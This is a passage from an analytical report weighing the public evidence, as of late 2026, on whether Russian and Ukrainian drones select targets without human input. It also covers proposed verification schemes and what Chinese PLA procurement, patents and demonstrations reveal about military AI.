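2. A "glass box", a sealed device whose design is public, turns this record into a short code called a hash and stamps it with the time. Changing a single bit of the record would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
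3. The operator's console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs the moment of firing.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors select an attack, at random or because they are suspicious, ask for its record and recompute the code.

If the codes match and the command came before the shot, the army has good evidence that somebody gave the command over a working link. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. He concedes that researchers still have to study ways of cheating and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they strike.

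Getting armies to consent is harder than the engineering. Russia opposes even a common procedure for reviewing new weapons, so it is hard to imagine it letting foreigners collect codes from its drones. Gubrud and Altmann wanted every remotely operated weapon registered, which has become harder now that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, by Kallenborn's count. The record also proves only that an operator gave a command, not that he thought about it. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator with only one group of targets on the screen "selects" it by saying "Go", and they wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Without that requirement, an officer who approved a list from Lavender without reading it would pass inspection.

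Kallenborn's 2025 proposal does not require the suspected country's consent. Investigators would collect downed drones and combine the forensic results with other traces, and governments would then be responsible for imposing sanctions. He expects this to discourage the worst uses of autonomous weapons, but not to stop all use.

Other researchers doubt that the usual methods of arms control can work. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2023 workshop, says governments have focused on hardware, such as exports of advanced chips, because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. That approach does little to control weapons that, according to Kallenborn, take only basic programming skills to build. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI arms control with the treaty on intermediate-range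 missiles, under which inspectors could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. AI has nothing comparable to measure, and methods for interpreting neural networks are not mature enough to give conclusive answers. Better methods would still show only what a weapon's software can do, but investigators of a past strike also need to know how the crew had set the weapon.

### Two answers in November 2026

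When the UN conference on lethal autonomous weapons opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, news reports differed on whether anyone was already using them. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the German news agency DPA, reported that experts saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in "some select instances", such as in Ukraine and the Middle East. CNA repeated the activists' claim five days later. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) said that AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza were "still controlled remotely by humans", and that some experts thought autonomous ones were months away.

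None of these reports identifies a particular attack. They also contradict each other less than they seem to, because the activists were talking about drones that *can* strike independently, while DPA's experts were talking about weapons in use. Both would be right if an army had issued drones with an automatic setting that no crew had ever switched on.

The word "fully" also makes a difference. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets through sensor processing "rather than human input". The Harpy and Phalanx fit that definition, so such weapons have been in use for decades. The International Committee of the Red Cross took it for granted in 2021 that autonomous weapons were in use, mostly against military objects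 and under close supervision. UNIDIR associates "true" lethal autonomy with more advanced abilities, such as changing tactics in combat and making decisions according to the laws of war, and nobody has shown that any weapon has them. Altmann wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons which search an area "do not yet exist", although the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars. He presumably counts the Harpy as merely automatic, as he and Gubrud had proposed for heat-seeking missiles.

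The choice of definition can therefore make countries appear to differ when they don't. Someone who calls Israel's Harpy drone automatic but calls a Russian drone with similar freedom autonomous will conclude that Russia has given up human control and Israel has not.

### When silence counts

Failure to find evidence counts against a claim only if the search would probably have found some had the claim been true. Suppose Ukrainian engineers examine 1,000 wrecks of one Russian drone model and find a working receiver in each. If the wrecks were a random sample, the engineers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of these drones lacked one. But they would learn almost nothing about how many crews had switched the receiver off.

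Ukraine is well placed to find evidence of how Russia uses its weapons, and its government has good reason to publicise Russian misconduct, although it might keep quiet about a weakness it hoped to exploit. If Russia were launching thousands of drones that could neither receive commands nor fly to fixed coordinates, somebody would probably have shown one to reporters. But a single brigade that used an automatic setting for one night could easily escape notice.

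Investigators have no Chinese battlefield to search, so the lack of any known autonomous strike by China is very weak evidence of what its crews would do in a war. They could learn more from China's weapons testing. Gubrud and Altmann argue that the most capable autonomous weapons need extensive trials under full autonomous control, which a country would struggle to hide. Years without any sign of such trials would be real evidence against a large Chinese programme, but only weak evidence against a simple one, since hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

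A lack of evidence isn't a sign that a government is hiding something, because outsiders may find just as little when an operator is in charge of every strike as when the government has secretly removed the operator.

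## Russian drones in Ukraine

Most claims about autonomy in Russian drones rest on the work of Ukrainian officers, engineers and volunteers, who take apart drones that failed to explode, publish photographs of the parts and argue over what the software did. Ukraine is at war and wants tighter controls on foreign chips and more air defence from its allies, so it matters how much of each claim outsiders have been able to check.

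### What jamming does to a drone

Most small attack drones send video to a pilot and receive commands by radio. Both armies jam these links along the front. A drone that loses its link in the last kilometre usually misses, even if its pilot has already seen the target and decided to hit it.

One answer is terminal guidance by machine vision, in which the drone keeps flying towards the image of a target the pilot has marked. In Telegraph India's *No way without AI*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says that without such software he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. His system has also learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and if he sets a point two or three kilometres out, it adjusts onto the car by itself. The pilot still picks the car this way, but leaves a little of the choice to the software.

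The other answer to jamming is fibre-optic cable. The drone unspools a thin glass fibre as it flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can steer or abort until the moment of impact. But the cable adds weight, reduces payload and shortens endurance, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Bondar works at CSIS and used to advise the government in Kyiv.

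Both armies tried machine vision and found it unreliable. After almost two years of tests, one Ukrainian manufacturer called it "raw" in May 2025 and said that small drones' cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Russia and Ukraine therefore turned to mass-producing fibre-optic drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Russian forces gained an advantage with them from mid-2024, and Ukraine was still trying to catch up a year later.

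In 2024, Russia responded to jamming mainly by flying drones on fibre-optic cables, which kept a human in control, whereas people who argue that machine speed will end human control tend to assume that jamming pushes armies to remove the human. Russia used cables because they worked and its autonomy software didn't, so this choice doesn't show what Russia will do once the software works.

Steering software can also make a drone much more effective without choosing its target. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes Bondar's estimate that Ukraine often needs only one or two AI-guided drones per target, down from eight or nine drones before. If every drone had the same chance of success, that would raise the success rate from about 12 percent to at least 50 percent. The estimate covers only Ukraine and comes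 from a former adviser to its government. The machine-vision drones of that period still relied on a person to pick the target, so an army could have this improvement and still let people choose the targets.

Software that chooses targets helps when the link fails before the pilot has seen anything to mark, or when the target is too far away for a cable. Pilots have also become prime targets themselves, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation.

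Commanders have a selfish reason to be cautious about autonomous drones. In *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), the Ukrainian news agency UNN interviewed an expert who warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, if only to bring the drone to the right area before it starts searching.

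### The Lancet and the Molniya

The Lancet is a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, a company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group. Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023, but it did not work well at first. Footage published in January 2024 shows a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. Western experts soon questioned how much the weapon could do on its own.

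In the attacks that Bondar describes, a separate reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station. The crew there selects one and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. Software matters mostly in the final approach. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he can then switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast-moving armoured vehicles. Bondar traces the name to IRRA, image-recognition software that ZALA sells for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. By this account, the Lancet is a weapon with terminal guidance and a human in the loop.

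ZALA has also publicised a Lancet strike on a Magura V7, a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Bondar saw such reports as a sign that the Lancet was moving towards supervised autonomy, in which software plays the decisive part once an attack has begun. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked like that of a drone under direct human control. Their judgment is more credible because Ukrainians have little to gain from making Russian weapons look better supervised than they are.

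The first version of the Molniya cost about $300, against roughly $50,000 for a Lancet, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. Volunteers designed the drone in garage workshops, using foam, plywood and civilian electronics, and the Russian state then paid for mass production. An operator designates a moving object that stands out from the background, and the drone's standard software then follows it. The software does not classify objects, so it can't tell a tank from a tractor or choose between them.

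In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets. According to Bondar, every mass-produced Molniya of that period had the basic guidance software. These launches are therefore the largest documented Russian use of AI in attack drones. In this kind of attack, a person picked the target. The developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that entered serial production in May 2025, similarly say it strikes by itself once operators have determined the target.

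### The V2U

The case for real autonomy is much stronger for the V2U, a small winged drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the drone's parts on a sanctions portal in June 2025 and said it could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Investigators found a camera, a laser rangefinder, a large drive that could store images of the terrain, and a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software.

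They also found a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), a crew could use this link to fly the drone manually through its camera. So the V2U of mid-2025 could operate with or without a pilot, and its parts don't show which way a crew used it.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who works closely with the army, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, partly to train the software. At that rate, Russia would launch 900 to 1,500 a month, more than the reported number of Lancets that September. The estimate comes from one observer and describes a period of testing, but it is too high for the launches to have been only a demonstration.

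That month Beskrestnov also described an attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. Seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived. Bondar treats the attack as evidence that the drones left a planned mission and selected targets as a group. But V2Us recovered the following month still contained modems, so a pilot could have seen the same vehicles and ordered the attack. Beskrestnov inferred from how the drones flew that they were choosing targets themselves, and neither account mentions a flight log. Long War Journal adds that if the software did pick the vehicles, it may have mistaken them for military ones, or its programmers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often use them.

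Whether the drones work together is also uncertain. Russian crews paint the wings in different colours, and observers think the drones use the colours to recognise each other through their cameras. Bondar says this interpretation fits the drones' behaviour but that nobody can confirm it.

In October and November 2025, Ukrainians recovered V2U drones with no modem or other means of outside communication. The crews knew at launch that they could not steer these drones or call them off. Bondar concludes that Russia was deliberately moving to full autonomy. But Russia may have removed the modem only to stop relying on a Ukrainian mobile network, as the earlier drones did.

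The missing modem alone doesn't show that the software chose the targets. Bondar reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that detects objects in images and normally assigns each one to a category such as "truck". But Bondar also says that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. These two claims don't fit together well, so it is unclear how selective the drone is.

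Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and she is right to hedge. A drone that has software for finding vehicles but cannot receive orders has little purpose unless it finds vehicles by itself. But the one attack she describes in detail, at Velykyi Burluk, happened months before the modems disappeared from the drones, and she describes no particular strike by the version without them.

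### The Shahed family

Russia builds its own version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone, under the name Geran. The standard Geran flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it does not select its own target.

Some newer Russian drones carry more software. A Ukrainian major general announced that air defence units had intercepted one called the MS001 in the Sumy region, carrying a Jetson Orin computer that can perform 67 trillion operations a second, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Tom's Hardware repeated a Ukrainian official's description of it as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. Nvidia replied that it doesn't sell these computers in Russia or design them for military use, but that doesn't show how the drone uses one. The same chip could keep the drone on course by comparing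 the ground with stored pictures. The public evidence on the MS001 is limited to the computer and a general's interpretation of it.

Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), an essay by a weapons specialist, describes a seeker on some Gerans that guides the drone after an operator selects the target. If the seeker generally works this way, these Gerans resemble a long-range Lancet.

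The jet-powered Geran-4 appeared in 2026. According to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, it can detect and strike targets on its own. Yurii Cherevashenko, the deputy commander of Ukraine's air force responsible for air defence, made a narrower claim in October, saying that it can recognise and follow certain objects. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region in late September, killing two railway workers. If the locomotive was moving, preset coordinates would not have been enough, but either a pilot watching video or onboard software could have guided the drone. Cherevashenko also believes that Russia uses AI to plan its raids, because the waves seem too well coordinated to have been planned without it, but he concedes that it's hard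 to judge how much AI Russia uses.

The same Nvidia module is also used in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the American analyst Rob Lee said Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans against Kyiv. He also said that automatic recognition still made a significant number of errors.

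### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer's article on the attack, published in August, is the best-documented report of a Russian drone that selected its own target.

Ukrainian investigators say that people programmed the drone to fly to this particular gas station. Once there, it looked for an object that it had learned to recognise, most likely the propane tanks. Their evidence, as Kramer and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian outlet, describe it, has several parts:

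- The Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Each of the drones that investigators opened contained a Jetson Orin.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack, including propane tanks.

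The code is the most important evidence because missing antennas alone would prove little, as the Polish newspaper report *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* (Rzeczpospolita) points out. But outsiders have checked only part of the evidence. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The code has not been published, and the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone hit a wall, so the point of impact doesn't show what it was aiming at either. Bondar told the Times that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a weaker claim than saying it proves what happened on 6 July.

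This evidence is still far better than the evidence about the Kargu-2 in Libya.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. If the investigators are right, that is accurate in the sense that nobody could stop the drone or approve its last move. It is misleading if it suggests that software decided to attack a gas station in a city, because a person made that decision and the software chose between objects on the site. Diplomats could disagree about whether those objects were a group of targets that people had picked out. If they were, the drone would fall outside the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon.

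The human choice of target also put civilians in danger. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at gas station pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. An ordinary preprogrammed drone sent to the same gas station could have killed the same people.

The Molniya used in July had the same cheap airframe as the standard model but new software. The standard model could follow only an object that an operator had designated, while this one had been trained to recognize what to look for. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and investigators had found similar wreckage before the fatal attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the weapon a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

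It is less certain that these were the first such civilian deaths. Bondar told the Times that they were, but her April report said that Russia kept deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". She may have meant people who were wounded, or she may doubt that software selected the victims of the earlier attacks.

### How far Russians trust the software

Russian makers and operators who speak in public mostly describe software that helps a person. The Lancet operator praised "Ira" for finishing an attack that he had begun. The drone company Kronshtadt presented its AI in 2021 as a way to support operators and manage missions. Both have reasons to be positive, since one is a soldier speaking to the media and the other is a seller. Neither asks for software that selects the targets.

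Kronshtadt's other announcements show that relying on advertising can lead analysts to overestimate Russian autonomy. From 2021 the company promoted a jet drone that would command up to ten smaller ones, which would reassign tasks among themselves in flight. CSIS found no evidence that Russia ever fielded such a swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed had seen none. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

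Russia's investment in people is more informative. In 2025 it set up a separate branch for unmanned systems, built around Rubicon, a unit that fights and also trains other drone crews. The branch may open its own academy as early as 2027. The government expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, though many of them will be engineers or civilians rather than military pilots. The plans for an academy suggest that Russia does not expect software to replace its drone crews soon.

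Moscow's control over what reaches the front is looser than its diplomats' papers suggest. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with "garage-level" development of drones, and Russia adopts the designs that perform well in combat. Nobody outside Russia seems sure which company makes the V2U. Under this system, engineers and a willing unit could try out target-choosing software before any general had decided how far to trust it. Bondar adds that the AI law Russia drafted in March 2026 exempts defence, so it would not settle that question either. Russia would still be responsible for a use that began this way, but it would be poor evidence of a national decision.

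### What Ukraine does with the same technology

Ukraine uses many of the same functions, and its officials talk about them more openly. Ukrainian developers demonstrated lock-on guidance in March 2024, and by late 2025 the country had dozens of such systems, some installed on thousands of drones. Ukraine's official position at that time was that a human must make any decision to strike.

Some Ukrainian drones now appear to be more autonomous. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards "a rough target area" more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, a report for the Turkish agency Anadolu, says that the recent strikes hit supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea. Teslova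 doesn't address whether an operator confirms each vehicle. If none does, the drones are operating like the opening section's imaginary loitering munition in its out-of-the-loop setting.

In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Meduza noted in August that no deaths had been reported from these tests.

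Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, also claimed in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown several kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, switched to what he called "Terminator mode", and found and killed Russian soldiers by themselves. SOFX reports that he described it as a single test about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so the story could help his business, but he was also admitting to something that much of the world condemns. If his account is true, Ukrainian drones killed soldiers autonomously about two years before the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

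Set side by side, the two countries' weapons differ less by nationality than by how much of the choice each leaves to software:

| Weapon | What a person chose | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet, standard Molniya (Russia) | The target | Nothing, it only steers |
| Lock-on drones (Ukraine) | The target | Little or nothing |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 (Russia) | The gas station | Probably the propane tanks |
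| V2U without a modem, late 2025 (Russia) | Probably a route or an area | Probably the target |
| Hornet, 2026 (Ukraine) | An area | The target, according to Janes |
| Quadcopters near Chasiv Yar (Ukraine) | An area | The target, according to the developer |

Russia and Ukraine face the same jamming and have developed similar weapons, although Ukraine depends on Western support and has said that humans must decide. This suggests that the war explains most of Russia's development of these weapons. Russian contempt for human control would not by itself explain why Ukraine has gone about as far.

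Neither Russia nor Ukraine relies mainly on drones that choose their own targets. Salon found no reliable counts, but reports suggest that drones with AI guidance of any kind are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed. Those that choose their own targets must be an even smaller share.

Fedorov described Ukraine's tests to a newspaper, while most of what we know about Russia's tests comes from Ukraine. The reported targets also differ: supply vehicles and military equipment for the Hornet, and gas stations in a city for Russia's tests of its new Molniya.

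### Killing civilians with a pilot in control

Russia's worst conduct with drones does not depend on autonomy. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a total 120 percent higher than the year before, according to Gerald Mako's article for the Lieber Institute. He summarises UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations as describing widespread and systematic attacks that deliberately target civilians to spread terror and drive people from their homes, and that may amount to crimes against humanity. The practice has become known as a "human safari".

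Mako's clearest example is the fibre-optic drone. Its pilot watches the video until impact, can turn the drone away at any moment, and can't blame jamming for a loss of control. Such a pilot could follow a cyclist down a road and kill him without breaking a UN rule that required a human in the loop for every strike.

Whether an army breaks the law of war is a separate question from whether it gives up human control, so evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. A pilot with full control can commit murder, and a Harpy crew may act lawfully with much less control. The Russian atrocities that people cite as proof that Russia is handing decisions to machines are real crimes, but they don't support that claim.

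Russia's attacks on civilians also weaken its argument in Geneva that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people. Greater accuracy protects civilians only when the person choosing the targets wants to spare them. If that person has chosen a gas station in a city, better recognition of propane tanks makes the attack worse.

The crimes are indirectly relevant to the question. Fear of breaking the law might make some governments hesitate to release a weapon that confuses a market with a military convoy, but it is unlikely to hold back a command that tolerates deliberate attacks on civilians. The remaining restraints on Russia are mostly practical, such as the danger to its own troops, the errors that Lee mentions and the low price of a cable.

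### The strongest conclusion for late 2026

Evidence available by early December 2026 supports the conclusion that Russia has used attack drones in combat that carried target-finding software and that nobody could direct or recall after launch. The V2U's software has probably chosen what to hit. In Zaporizhzhia, drone software probably chose an aim point at a place that people had selected. Russia has therefore clearly reached the fourth step, fielding the capability, on the scale from writing about autonomy to using it. It has probably taken the fifth step, use with no human choice of target, in some attacks, but no published evidence establishes this beyond reasonable doubt for any single strike.

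The evidence does not support the broader claim that Russia has given up human control of its drones. In the attacks Russia is known to carry out in large numbers, a person picks the target and often watches until the drone hits it. There is no public order, manual or doctrine instructing Russian units to let software choose targets.

This conclusion may not last long. Lee expects Russia to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI into them. The conclusion will hold if those weapons mainly use AI to navigate and to hit a building that a person has chosen, but not if Ukrainians start recovering large numbers that carry a list of target types and no assigned target.

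## Chinese procurement, exercises and arms exports

China has fought no recent major war, so outsiders have to infer its practice from what the PLA buys, tests and displays, and from what Chinese companies sell abroad. A purchase or parade can show that the PLA wants or has a capability. Exported Chinese weapons have seen more combat than the PLA's own, and foreign crews decide how to use the exported weapons.

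### What the PLA buys

The PLA posts notices for much of its routine purchasing online so that companies can bid. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have made the most detailed public studies of these notices. A request shows what a unit wants, while an award notice names the company that won the contract and so is better evidence of what the unit will get.

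For CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in 2021, the researchers gathered 66,207 notices from the PLA and state-owned arms companies, dated between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They kept the 18,354 public notices that announced an equipment contract, and searched the contract names for 14 broad terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm". That produced 523 contracts. They then removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education, which the search had caught because of the word "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public contracts, and the researchers sorted them by use:

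| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other (by subtraction) | 41 | 12% |

The table has no row for autonomous weapons. The vehicle contracts are the closest category, but they include at least five for underwater vehicles and four for satellite projects, and many of the aircraft may have been ordinary remotely piloted drones. Nearly all the notices describe the vehicle as "intelligent", and the researchers found it difficult to tell remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. The share of contracts that concerned autonomous weapons is therefore unknown, and the 35 percent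 figure does not measure it.

Decision support falls mostly under command and control, which accounted for only 15 contracts. One was for a model to help the ground force's battalion and company commanders make decisions. Where the researchers could find enough detail, the software seemed designed to support people's decisions rather than replace them. In *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, an essay for Politico, a member of the team concluded that China did not appear to be focused on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch.

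That conclusion applies only to what the PLA buys in public. The 205 AI contracts with a stated price averaged $240,000, and the cheapest, for an alarm system, cost $1,300. The researchers think that China's major weapons programmes are probably classified. In their data, the PLA had classified about a quarter of all the notices and more than half of those that set out a requirement, which supports this view. CSET warned in its summary of the study that laboratories affiliated with the Chinese military were working on target recognition and fire control, which autonomous weapons could use.

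*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 to find out who sells AI to the PLA. The 2,090 notices with a price came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, so the contracts were still small. Awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives it as 16 percent.

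Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied requests rather than awards. They used keywords and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related requests, then read a large subset themselves. They deliberately don't report what share of requests each use accounts for, because many requests are too vague to classify and others cover several tasks. They found no requests for major weapons systems, but they left most requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles for a future study, so their work is much better evidence on decision support than on autonomous weapons. It is also hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

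Counts of Chinese military AI purchases vary widely by source. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), published by Datenna, a company that sells such data, counts 1,617 tenders since 2020 by searching more than 850,000 records for two Chinese words for "smart". CSET uses a much broader definition, which includes hardware that *may* contain AI, and finds more than five times as many in two years. A headline figure of thousands of AI tenders may include base security cameras and translation software.

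### Where the requests fall in an attack

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its identity and position, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for help with finding, fixing and tracking, and a few were for assessing damage. The PLA wanted software to recognise ships by combining data from several sensors, pick out submarines in sonar data, and spot camouflaged soldiers. All of these tools can inform a decision that a person makes.

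In a few requests, the PLA asked for technology for the weapon itself, to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and to improve how torpedoes home in on submarines. A crew that always chose the target ship itself would still want this, because the missile has to find that ship among waves and other traffic. The same technology could also let a missile search an area for any ship of a given class, so the requests don't show which use the PLA intends.

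Another request was for a system to coordinate autonomous platforms, with feedback on "human or agent scheduling". An agent here is software, so the PLA wanted either people or software to be able to assign tasks. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects many sensors with many weapons to shorten the time between detecting a ship and firing at it. The PLA can decide later whether an officer still has to approve the shot.

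PLA writing leaves it unclear whether Xi wants AI to make up for officers he doesn't trust, and the purchasing documents offer only limited evidence that he does. In their summary, Probasco and colleagues state as fact that the PLA sees decision-support systems as compensation for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, but in their conclusions they say only that the PLA "may be" particularly interested in them for that reason. The requests they quote describe what the software should do, such as predicting how a political event will develop, and none mentions weak officers. The American, Israeli and Ukrainian armies have also bought decision-support software, without the same distrust of officers.

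### DeepSeek, tenders and patents

Since early 2025, much of the press coverage has been about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download and adapt. Reuters (2025) reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned its rival Qwen. In a Jamestown Foundation report, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of such notices in six months. By their account, the platform that publishes them posts around 25,000 notices a day.

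Most of these uses have little to do with choosing targets. A language model can summarise reports, compare plans or answer questions, and Cheung and Lau mention an aircraft designer who uses DeepSeek for aeronautics research. Recognising a truck through a drone's camera requires image software, which armies were using long before DeepSeek existed. The PLA's use of DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence about weapons, but better evidence that officers will soon be consulting chatbots.

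Reuters also saw two dozen tenders and patents in which military bodies tried to enable drones to recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. Beihang University, for instance, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" threats, the PLA's phrase for drones and light aircraft. This is air defence, where militaries everywhere have given machines the most freedom. A patent doesn't show that anyone has built the invention, and Reuters could not establish that all the products existed.

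CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* gives the boldest description of Chinese plans. It is a notice of an article in The Diplomat about research on lethal swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in Taiwan. It says the PLA's programme "seeks to delegate battlefield decision-making to AI", so that strikes need minimal human oversight. The article rests on research linked to the PLA, which can show what engineers are trying to make possible, but it would take an order or a manual to show that commanders intend to allow it.

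Recorded Future (2025), an American intelligence company, warns that sellers of generative AI tools for Chinese military intelligence probably exaggerate. The same warning applies to most of the brochures that analysts quote.

### What people did in the demonstrations

Chinese displays of military AI fall roughly into robot vehicles, simulations and swarms. Reports usually describe the machines in detail but barely mention the operators.

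In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour, according to Reuters. The advertised autonomy is in the driving, and nothing in the report suggests that the P60 selects targets. Norinco did not answer questions about the vehicle.

Chinese state media have also published images of armed robot dogs, made by Unitree, in military drills. The pictures don't show whether a soldier with a remote control was aiming the gun. In November 2024, the PLA requested robot dogs that could scout in packs and clear explosives. Autonomy in those tasks keeps soldiers out of danger and doesn't involve choosing whom to kill. Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone supplied the requested dogs.

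The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the main attraction at Beijing's September 2025 military parade was unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. The pilot of the accompanying jet is the natural supervisor for such an aircraft, but a parade cannot show whether the pilot will choose its targets, approve them or only send it ahead.

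People have taken part in Chinese military simulations both as opponents and as students. Chinese media reported in June 2021 that a program had beaten one of the PLA's top pilots in a simulated dogfight. The Americans had already staged a similar contest. PLA schools also buy war games to train officers. DataExa sells one such game, AlphaWar, named after the program that learned to play the computer game StarCraft. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control produced its "War Game in Taiwan Strait 2019" with an American-style commercial game that costs only $80.

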